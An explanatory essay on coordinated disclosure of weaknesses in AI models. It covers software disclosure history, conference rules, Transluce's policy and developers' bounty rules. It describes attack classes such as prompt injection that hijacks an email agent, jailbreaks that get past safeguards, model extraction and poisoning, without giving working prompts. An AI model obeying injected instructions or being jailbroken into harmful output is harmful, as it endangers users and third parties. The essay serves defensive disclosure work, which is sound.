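# Reporting weaknesses in AI models: academic publication, vulnerability disclosure and how fixes reach deployed systems

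## How software flaws are disclosed, and why AI models are harder

AI models reach the public with weaknesses that their developers missed. University researchers, security firms, hobbyists and sometimes rival AI companies find many of them. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, and when. The standard practice in software security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. *Why We Wrote This Guide*, from CERT/CC, the oldest body that coordinates such reports, reduces the process to asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. AI companies and the academics who study their models have adopted much of this practice, though it fits AI models less well than it fits ordinary programs.

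People in the field use four words for things that go wrong, and not always consistently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, gives "flaw" the widest meaning: any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, written or unwritten. An "incident" is a real event that has caused harm, loss or such a breach. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and security people "vulnerability", which in practice implies that somebody could exploit the condition.

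If an assistant that reads its user's e-mail obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message, it has a flaw. The flaw is also a vulnerability, because the stranger could use it to steal mail. If the assistant tends to mix up medicine doses, that is a hazard that involves no attacker. Once mail has been stolen or a patient has taken the wrong dose, an incident has occurred.

### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

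In November 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, spread by itself through several thousand computers. Within weeks, the US military's research agency responded by founding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in Pittsburgh, which has passed reports between people who find flaws and vendors ever since. Otherwise, knowledge of new bugs stayed within small groups. *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by the security company Duo, describes Zardoz, a closed mailing list from 1989 whose wary members only hinted at what they had found.

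Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993, followed the opposite principle, full disclosure. Members posted the details of bugs publicly, often with working attack code. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran the list, defended full disclosure in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. He wrote that quiet reporting assumes the honest finder is the first finder, but attackers have often known about the same bug for months or years. Attack code also tended to surface while the vendor was still working on a patch. Critics replied that overworked administrators could not keep up and that publication armed attackers.

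Neither side had good evidence. Rauch pointed to a published attack on the IIS web server that left millions of machines open but led to relatively few break-ins, though he conceded that nobody could say what would have happened without publication. The critics got a better example a few years later. David Litchfield had demonstrated attack code for a database server at a conference in 2002, and he later realised that whoever wrote the Slammer worm may have used it as a template. Slammer infected 75,000 machines within minutes, according to Duo.

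The compromise that emerged relies on deadlines. In 2000 a researcher known as "rain forest puppy" posted a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a report. It set no deadline for the repair and required only that vendors stay in touch, but a vendor that ignored the finder could expect the flaw to be published. In 2010 Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated disclosure", and an international standard for vendors followed in 2014. That year Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for bugs in anybody's software and holds vendors to a fixed deadline. Early in 2015 it published the details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft released a patch. The period between the private report and publication is called the embargo, and 90 days became a common length.

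Since 1999 the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), run by the non-profit MITRE, has given each publicly known vulnerability a single name, so that people can be sure they mean the same bug. Vendors published disclosure policies, which set out what outsiders may report and how. Many began to pay for valid reports through bug bounties, which three well-known researchers had pressed for in 2009 under the slogan "No More Free Bugs". Researchers still worried about legal action. In 2008 a court barred three MIT students from presenting weaknesses in Boston's subway tickets days before their talk, even though they had already met the transit authority. Researchers therefore look for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith work from legal action.

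### One report, from discovery to advisory

The free program curl fetches data from web addresses and is built into many other applications. Its maintainers publish nearly everything about how they handle reports. On September 30, 2023, Jay Satiro privately told them about a bug in the way curl connects through a SOCKS5 proxy, a kind of relay server. If a site's name was longer than 255 bytes, curl was supposed to look up the address itself and pass only that address to the proxy. During a slow connection, it could fail to do this and instead copy the whole name into a block of memory, which would overflow if the name was long enough, according to curl's *CVE-2023-38545* (2023).

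*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handles such a report. Stenberg founded the project, whose security team had seven members at the time. The team first checks whether the problem is real, and usually it is not. If it is, they agree on a severity with the reporter, develop a patch, and write an advisory that lists the affected versions and the exact code change that introduced the flaw. The project can assign its own CVE numbers, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to do it.

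The team rated Satiro's bug High, and Satiro wrote the patch. On October 3 the team told a private mailing list for makers of Linux and similar systems, who needed time to prepare their own updates. For bugs this serious, the team usually waits until about 48 hours before release to add the fix to the public code, where anyone can read it. On October 11, eleven days after the report, it released version 8.4.0 together with the advisory. Stenberg published a longer account the same day, *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023), and called the bug the project's worst in a long time. After publication, another researcher, RyotaK, noticed that an attacker could misuse the overlong name even where the memory was large enough, and the team added this to the advisory.

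Few reports are so urgent. Stenberg counted two vulnerabilities above Medium severity among the roughly eighty that the curl project had confirmed over about five years. A more typical example is curl's *CVE-2026-9545* (2026), a Low-severity vulnerability that Eunsoo Kim of Microsoft reported on May 19, 2026. Version 8.21.0 fixed it 36 days later, on June 24.

AI has since changed parts of this routine. Stenberg told The Stack that curl's bounty had brought in about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for more than $100,000. The project ended the bounty in January 2026 because, LWN reported, too many people were submitting worthless reports written with AI. Curl still takes reports through HackerOne, after a short and unhappy move elsewhere described in Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026), but no longer pays for them. The maintainers now ask people to report Low and Medium problems publicly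 from the start and keep private reporting for the serious ones.

Embargoes are getting shorter too. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Since 2021, the team had given vendors 90 days to fix a bug and users another 30 to install the fix. She no longer sees value in the extra 30 days because attackers with language models can now turn a patch into an attack almost immediately. Since November 13, 2026, the team has published vulnerabilities 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

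Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes a similar cut for bugs that the company reports to others. From January 1, 2027, it allows 30 days for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 days for the rest. Both organisations give essentially the reason Rauch gave in 1999, that someone else will soon find the same bug. That reason is stronger now that AI models can find bugs too. Both also allow for slow repairs. Project Zero made exceptions for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and Anthropic will negotiate when a repair means changing a technical standard.

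### What changes when the product is a model

Any given version of curl either contained Satiro's bug or did not. The maintainers owned the code, the patch removed the cause, and users had good reason to install it. With an AI model, any of these conditions can fail.

A weakness in a model may show up only in some attempts. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) starts from the fact that models are expected to make mistakes. One spam message that gets past a filter gives the vendor little information, but an easy method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. A reporter therefore usually has to show a rate, which is hard to check. Suppose a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should block) works in 2% of independent attempts. An engineer who tries it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no success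 (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) and may well close the report, while an attacker who tries it 200 times has about a 98% chance of getting through. A repair is hard to check for the same reason. After 100 failed attempts in a row, the success rate could still be up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence.

It can also be unclear whether the behaviour is a fault. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, and biased answers do not obviously damage any of these. Cattell and colleagues prefer to measure behaviour against what the developer has written about the model's purpose and limits, so the same output could be a flaw in a consumer chatbot but normal in a raw model meant for further training. This approach depends on good documentation, and they note that the French company Mistral's was too sparse for the purpose. A developer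 that promises little would also have few flaws to report under this definition.

It can also be hard to know whom to tell about a weakness in an AI model. Some weaknesses carry over from one company's model to its rivals', and Longpre and colleagues found that the organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to contact each developer separately. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a shared flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and he brought the vendors together in secret until they could release patches on the same day, though the details leaked soon afterwards. Kaminsky could work out who the vendors were, but CERT/CC could not say whom to coordinate with when it issued a notice that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, are open to deliberately misleading inputs. The inventors of the method had deployed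 nothing, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Anthropic has argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers need a way to warn one another.

Even a developer that accepts a report may have no simple patch. The faulty behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, rather than from a single line of code that someone could correct. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose as possible remedies, all of which take far more work than Satiro's patch. They also point out that customers of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using. Once the company changes something, outsiders can no longer reproduce the original problem, so the finder has trouble proving that it existed and cannot easily tell whether the company fixed it or only blocked the reported examples. The problem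 may also return in the next model.

Operators of hosted models can at least deliver fixes quickly. According to CERT/CC, cloud services can often update most customers quickly, while fixes for installed software wait for users to act, and household devices may need physical replacement. Downloaded models are harder still to fix, because their weights, the numbers that training produces, sit on other people's machines. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one. Old copies of curl also stay in use, but their owners have a reason to update because they are the people at risk, whereas somebody who keeps a downloaded model because its safeguards fail benefits from keeping the old version. For that kind of weakness, an embargo can give honest operators time to add their own protection, but it will not get the existing copies fixed, however long it lasts.

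### Where a fix can be made

A mitigation is any change that removes a weakness or makes it harder or more expensive to exploit. It does not have to involve changing the model. Companies rarely publish how long their fixes take, so the times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

- Limits on the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model and receive its output. The operator can withhold some detail of the output or cap the number of requests within hours or days; the computing cost is small, but honest customers lose the same feature. Cattell and colleagues cite this remedy for ProofPudding, the first CVE for an issue that a machine-learning model had caused.
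- The serving software, which queues requests and sends back replies. Engineers can patch it like any other program, in days or weeks, and the price is often slower or bulkier responses.
- Hardware settings. An operator can clear a processor's memory between jobs, or stop customers from sharing one, within days or weeks, at the cost of capacity; a flaw in the chip itself may have to wait months for its manufacturer.
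- Safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that check a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and block some of them. A company can update one in days or weeks, but it adds computing to every request and turns away some harmless ones.
- Retraining. Further training of an existing model takes weeks and a new model takes months and far more money, and either can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, so the developer has to test everything again.
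- The training data. Filtering out harmful or planted material costs little beside a full training run, but it does nothing until the next run, which may be months away.

A company can quickly block a reported attack with a classifier and train the model against it later, though the model itself remains vulnerable until then. This works only if the company runs the model. Anyone who runs downloaded weights also controls the interface, serving software, hardware and any classifier, and can turn the protections off. For those models, the developer can only retrain and use cleaner data, which helps only people who download the next version.

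## What researchers are expected to do before they publish

Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, and each conference issues a call for papers that sets conditions for authors. Security researchers who study AI models submit to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and USENIX Security, while machine-learning researchers submit to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The two fields overlap, and USENIX Security invites papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection (text in a web page or file that a model wrongly treats as an instruction) and data poisoning (planting material in training data). Researchers who find a new jailbreak can therefore choose, to some extent, which conference's rules to follow.

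### Conference rules

IEEE S&P has the firmest rule. For its 2027 meeting, authors who have found a vulnerability in a deployed system must tell the vendor by the rebuttal deadline, when their answers to reviewers' questions are due. The organisers strongly recommend telling the vendor before submission. Authors who haven't done so must explain why in the paper and describe their plan for disclosure, and the chairs allow more time only in exceptional cases. Since the conference has no conditional acceptance, reviewers cannot accept a paper on the promise of a later report, and they may reject it because the vendor doesn't know yet. IEEE S&P sets no minimum time between telling the vendor and publishing. Authors deliver the final version of an accepted paper within a month, and it goes online immediately.

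USENIX has instead loosened its requirements. Its preliminary call for papers for August 2027 does not explicitly require authors to notify vendors, and the ethics appendix, mandatory the year before, is now only "strongly encouraged". Reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds. Final versions of papers accepted in the first round are due on January 14, 2027, but authors can wait for a fix by asking to keep them offline until the symposium opens on August 11, almost seven months later.

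In security research, reviewers' expectations seem to matter more than written rules. For *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026) read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences going back to 2018. Most did not specifically address disclosure, yet Koch and colleagues describe it as effectively a requirement for any security paper that detects vulnerabilities. If a researcher submitted such a paper to USENIX without disclosing first, a reviewer would probably still raise the omission.

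Machine-learning conferences ask for less, and their reviewers have no comparable tradition. NeurIPS (2026) says only that authors who expose a security vulnerability "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". The NeurIPS code of ethics, which contains the same sentence, sets no deadline, so the timing depends on the company's procedures. Some companies have no written procedures. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of 264 AI vendors, found that 64% had a disclosure channel. Enforcement is also weaker in ordinary review. NeurIPS holds a second round of ethics review, mainly for papers that the main reviewers flag, but the main reviewers alone decide on acceptance. The organisers can, however, revoke a paper's publication for a breach of the code.

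In 2024 ICML referred authors to the NeurIPS guidelines for a fuller discussion of ethics. In 2025 it illustrated its "Privacy and Security" category with personal data in datasets, which is a different problem from an attack on a model. For 2026 it gave authors unlimited space for a statement of their work's impact.

Under the ICLR code of ethics, last reviewed in August 2020, researchers should disclose potential problems to "any party that may deploy the system", but the code has no specific rule for vulnerabilities and sets no timing. A separate ethics statement is optional. ICLR reviews papers in public, so a vulnerability can become known before the vendor has had time to fix it. For the 2027 conference, authors submitted by September 16, 2026, and public discussion opened on October 29. To give a vendor 90 days before that discussion, researchers had to send the report by July 31,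 almost seven weeks before the paper was due. If an author withdraws a paper after the deadline, ICLR keeps it online and adds the authors' names.

All these conferences ask for code, which for an attack paper may mean a working attack. NeurIPS and ICLR encourage authors to submit it, and IEEE S&P strongly encourages it. USENIX has the strictest rule and makes acceptance conditional on the public release of everything that can be public. It also has the clearest exception, which lets authors cite "adversarial risk" and show the material only to the reviewers.

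University ethics boards exist mainly to protect human subjects, and Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, note that boards may decline to review vulnerability disclosure or lack the expertise to do so. In one case, researchers sent flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, without their consent, to see whether they would accept it. The university's board ruled that this was not human-subjects research. The researchers later withdrew the paper, and the controversy prompted leading security conferences to create their own ethics committees.

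### How many authors report notifying anyone

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks against language models and defences for them. They searched each paper for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company" that might show its authors had contacted a vendor. None of the 80 declared coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics.

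The count of zero probably makes practice look worse than it was. Some of the papers proposed defences, and many of the attacks targeted models that the researchers had trained themselves or old public ones such as Google's BERT, where a report would have achieved little. Some researchers may also have notified somebody without mentioning it. Still, even the papers that used newer proprietary models, including OpenAI's, did not mention notifying anyone.

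Security papers have a much better record of disclosure when they have something to report. Koch and colleagues sampled 23 papers that had actively looked for vulnerabilities, and 16 described a disclosure. Only four of 19 papers on privacy violations did. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 257 of the 1,154 papers from the four top security conferences of 2024 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, though most of the papers without any ethics discussion were theoretical or proposed better designs, so they had no vendor to notify. Neither count separates out AI papers, so the comparison with Lent and colleagues is rough, but the choice of papers alone cannot explain the gap between 16 of 23 and none of 80.

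Lent and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers are under pressure to test an attack on as many models as possible, which makes it hard to contact every developer personally. Some public models no longer have a maintainer. Lent and colleagues still advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to state in the paper that they did so. For a public model, they suggest at least trying its provider or the platform that hosts it. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 gave OpenAI 90 days.

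Researchers who tell the vendor about a vulnerability before their paper is reviewed also spare reviewers an awkward choice. Lent and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a reviewer who works in industry opens an anonymous submission and finds a severe vulnerability in their employer's product. Warning the employer would protect users but break the confidentiality of peer review. The case is realistic for AI, since the 2027 IEEE S&P committee includes people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its members may not share submissions outside the review.

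Some researchers decide that they don't need to notify the companies whose models they test. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, describes successful jailbreaks of production models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author notified none of the three companies, reasoning that the general approaches were already in the literature and that the study had found no new technical vulnerability. Yet the paper omits the exact prompts because they could help attackers. This weakens the case for not notifying the companies, because the prompts could also help a company that may know the general approach but not that it works on the current model.

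### The argument over publishing attacks

Rauch and his critics argued in the 1990s about whether publishing software bugs helped attackers or defenders more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe took up the question for AI and argued that the answer depends particularly on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and whether defenders can turn the knowledge into adequate protection. Publishing a software bug often helps defenders more, because the bug can then be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that it held for their own field.

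Lent and colleagues argue for openness, including releasing attack code where appropriate. They say that attackers will always find the time to rebuild an attack from a paper's description, while defenders are busy and benefit more from code they can run straight away. Keeping attacks secret also tends to create a false sense of security, and researchers cannot improve defences against methods they have never seen. By their count, 36% of the papers in the sample came without usable code.

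Speed can also be an argument for caution. Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited vulnerabilities it studied within a day of disclosure. Defenders who learn of a vulnerability at the same time as attackers need something they can do that day. A server administrator can install a patch or switch the server off. Customers of a hosted AI model can stop using it or restrict what it can access, but only the company can repair it. A private report to the company therefore provides much of the defensive benefit, at least at first. Publication adds pressure on a company that would otherwise do nothing, and it informs other developers whose models may share the weakness.

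Researchers have less reason to delay publication when nobody is going to fix the weakness. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a vulnerable implanted medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Patients arguably have a right to know about the vulnerability, but knowing may only frighten them. The paper uses cases like this to show that moral theories can support opposite decisions, and that security researchers may never agree on some of these cases. An AI model that nobody maintains raises a milder version of the problem, since its users can usually switch to another model.

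Researchers also disagree about which papers are dangerous. In Lent and colleagues' sample, some researchers who wrote defence papers thought their work could not be misused, while another team worried that attackers would study its defence to get around it. The possible harm and the chance of a repair vary so much that one rule for all AI papers would suit many of them badly. A working set of prompts against a live product is the easiest case, because withholding it for two months hinders other researchers little and gives the company time to act.

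### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has written these distinctions into a policy. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- it is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable;
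- malicious users could exploit it to do concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help;
- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Ordinary software vulnerabilities usually qualify, as do a small minority of failures in a model's safeguards. These include severe failures involving cyberattacks or biology, and universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of blocked requests. Most of the problems Transluce studies in models count as behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and poor handling of users' mental health.

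When Transluce finds a security vulnerability, it generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

For a behavioural flaw, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. Immediate publication looks better than a 60-day wait if, for example, a chatbot tends to agree with users who are losing touch with reality. The developer may need months of retraining to change this, attackers gain nothing from learning about it, and families who know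 about it could switch to another product right away.

The third condition for a security vulnerability is hard to apply. A safety classifier may block the reported examples of a universal jailbreak but leave the model itself vulnerable. It is debatable whether that counts as a specific fix. If it doesn't, researchers would not be expected to give advance notice of the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix. In the worst cases, Transluce may make an exception and withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as how to produce biological or chemical weapons, especially when nobody can patch the model because its weights are public.

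Transluce may also give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has shown a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy and not retaliate, and it protects Transluce from legal threats before publication, but it also puts the developer's customers at risk if an attack becomes public before it is fixed. The 60-day period may also not apply to a cooperative company that gives Transluce privileged access under a confidentiality agreement, because Transluce then follows the spirit of its policy only as far as the contract allows.

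Transluce designed the policy to be consistent with AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and implement a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. Transluce's summary of the requirement does not include a number of days, so two evaluators could both meet it and give developers quite different amounts of warning. Developers could at least look up the terms in advance.

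### Tiered release

Withholding the details of an attack makes the result harder to check. Under tiered release, the public gets the general finding, while reviewers and affected vendors get the actual prompts, data or code. The USENIX exception for adversarial risk works this way. ICLR authors can do something similar by posting a link visible only to reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them, whereas code uploaded with the paper becomes public. *ADVERSA* offers its withheld material to researchers who ask. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a catalogue of 41 risk patterns in commercial language models, gives the scoring rules in full but the prompts only in abstracted form.

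Readers then have to trust that the material shown to reviewers is the material behind the published result. A cryptographic commitment removes part of that need. The author puts the prompts and results in a file *m*, picks a long random number *r*, and runs both through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 64 characters:

*c* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *m*)

The author prints *c* in the paper and keeps *r* and *m* private. Anyone who later receives *r* and *m* can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *c*. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and preparing two files that share the same *c* would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best general method. Without the random number, somebody who suspected what a short file contained could hash the guess and see whether it matched.

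A commitment proves that the file has not changed since the author published *c*, but not that the prompts ever worked, because an author could invent results before hashing them. Someone independent still has to run the attack, preferably before the company alters the model. Commitments could also help with testing fixes. Transluce may keep back some of its attack prompts to test later whether a developer has fixed the whole problem or only the reported examples. If it published a commitment to those prompts on the day of the report, the developer could later verify that Transluce had not chosen harder ones after seeing the fix.

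## What companies accept, refuse and forbid

Before reporting a weakness, a researcher has to find out whether the company accepts reports of that kind. Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh read the rules of 264 companies that sell AI products and presented their findings at USENIX Security in 2026 as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. The title quotes Google's reason for sending some reports to a separate programme.

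### What the policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods chose companies from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, in web searches, on the company's site and in its security.txt file, a standard file that tells researchers where to send reports. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. The other 168 had a document of some kind. About 40% of the whole sample paid bounties and 16% accepted reports without paying, while 21 companies published little more than a contact address.

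Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI weaknesses. For these, the team compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Three companies made such changes in 2021 and 2022 combined, and at least twenty did in 2024. Some changes came long after the research. In 2016, academics published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by querying it. Google and Microsoft became the first companies to accept reports of such attacks in 2023.

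Piao, Li and Woods then counted how often the policies explicitly accept or refuse each kind of weakness. These are some of their counts:

| Weakness | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
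| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports of weaknesses that break an ordinary security rule, such as keeping customers' data separate, or that threaten the company's own property. The threat to property is probably why they accept reports of model extraction so often. They are much less willing to accept reports about what a model says to the person using it.

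The team also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database and with academic papers from four security conferences (260 according to the abstract, 359 according to the method section). Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The papers, like the policies, focused on technical problems. The real mismatch between incidents and policies may be smaller, because the database relies heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults somebody than a data leak that was quietly repaired.

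A company's published policy is also weak evidence of how it handles reports. Piao, Li and Woods classed 103 companies as "restrictive", but only seven of these explicitly refused all AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel that the team could find. Cursor, a coding tool, was among the 115 "silent" companies, whose policies did not address AI weaknesses, yet it had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. Ten companies ran private programmes that outsiders could not inspect. Companies that accept reports may also fail to act on them. Piao, Li and Woods note that Boucher and colleagues got little response when they told several vendors of commercial language software that invisible characters could mislead it, and that most of the vendors did not fix the problem at the time.

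Google received more than 140 reports in the first year after it extended its bug bounty to generative AI, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). About one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate for Google's other bounties. So the AI reports that Google accepted for review seem to have fared about as well as ordinary bug reports.

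### Current rules at five developers

Several large developers have rewritten their rules since the survey ended. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties, but they differ in what else they accept and where they direct people who have found a jailbreak.

OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety. The security bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities and now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* (2026), open since March, covers abuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. These include text that hijacks a user's AI agent, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways around account bans. OpenAI may also pay for other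 flaws that lead directly to user harm, if there are discrete steps to fix them. The safety bounty and OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers both exclude jailbreaks.

A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify for the safety bounty. This makes reports easy to check, because an engineer who tries a qualifying attack five times has about a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.5⁵). But an injection that works one time in five does not qualify, even though an attacker who got it in front of 1,000 users' agents could expect to hijack about 200 of them.

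Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 covers its infrastructure and code. The company pays nothing under this policy for reports of jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations, but asks people to report them by e-mail with enough detail to reproduce the problem. In January 2026, Anthropic also had a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. Under the bounty policy, it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other companies about similar weaknesses in those companies' services.

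Google opened a separate AI bounty in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). The top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google also pays for attacks that leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters. It excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections in themselves, but an injected instruction that made Gemini send out a victim's mail would presumably count as a data leak. Google froze its bounty for open-source software in 2026 amid a flood of poor AI-written reports (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

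Meta also excludes jailbreaks and problems with model content, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Piao, Li and Woods had placed Meta, along with Google and Anthropic, among the nine companies that most actively supported AI reports. The two findings are compatible because a company can welcome AI reports in general while rejecting jailbreaks.

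xAI, now called SpaceXAI, paid $250 to $20,000 for conventional vulnerabilities under the policy it published in its security.txt file, which expired in June 2026. It sent jailbreaks and prompt injections to a separate safety address and offered no payment for them. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted much the same rule from its bounty page.

### Why companies refuse jailbreaks

Google has explained its refusal in the most detail. Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons in 2024:

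- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing all of them may be impossible.

They added that staff who cannot reproduce a report don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred tries.

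Other companies give overlapping reasons. Of the policies that Piao, Li and Woods read, eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven described the behaviour as expected, and five, including Meta's, mentioned poor reproducibility. Only two, including OpenAI's, included the claim that such problems cannot be patched directly.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is convincing when somebody gets a chatbot to swear, but not when the answer helps the user hurt other people, for example by building a weapon. Duplicate reports are a reason not to pay, but a company can read reports without paying for them. Even if nobody can block every jailbreak, blocking one that is already circulating stops the people who would have copied it.

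By 2025 Google was arguing that a bounty is the wrong format for reporting problems with content. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. This makes some sense, because to reproduce a jailbreak, staff need to know which model produced the answer and in what context, and a button inside the product can record both.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting buttons and found them unsatisfactory. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. One button let them mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the report. Another led to a form for reporting illegal content, which carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had room to describe a jailbreak that worked across many questions, which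 is what an engineer would most need to know. Google has also said that such problems need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

Their most specific complaint concerns xAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address xAI lists for safety reports. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI tells people who report problems, "We take every report seriously." Somebody may have acted on the message without answering, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did.

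Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may play a part. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that plaintiffs could use a developer's records of its model's risks as evidence of negligence. This would give a company a reason not to acknowledge a report, but there is no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which could also result from understaffing.

They also object that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an interest in rating them as minor because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Even Gleave, who has contacts at many of these companies, finds that they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. An independent expert who could hear appeals would help, as would an independent clearinghouse, which Barton-Cooper and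 Gleave propose for the longer term.

One of their claims is too strong, at least for Anthropic. They write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a biological or chemical jailbreak safely and directly to developers, but Anthropic had both a public form for biological threats and an e-mail address for jailbreaks in general. As xAI's case suggests, having an address doesn't mean a company handles reports well.

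### Paid reports and permanent silence

OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception to their refusal by paying for universal jailbreaks that get their models to give dangerous biological information. They do so only through private programmes that require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

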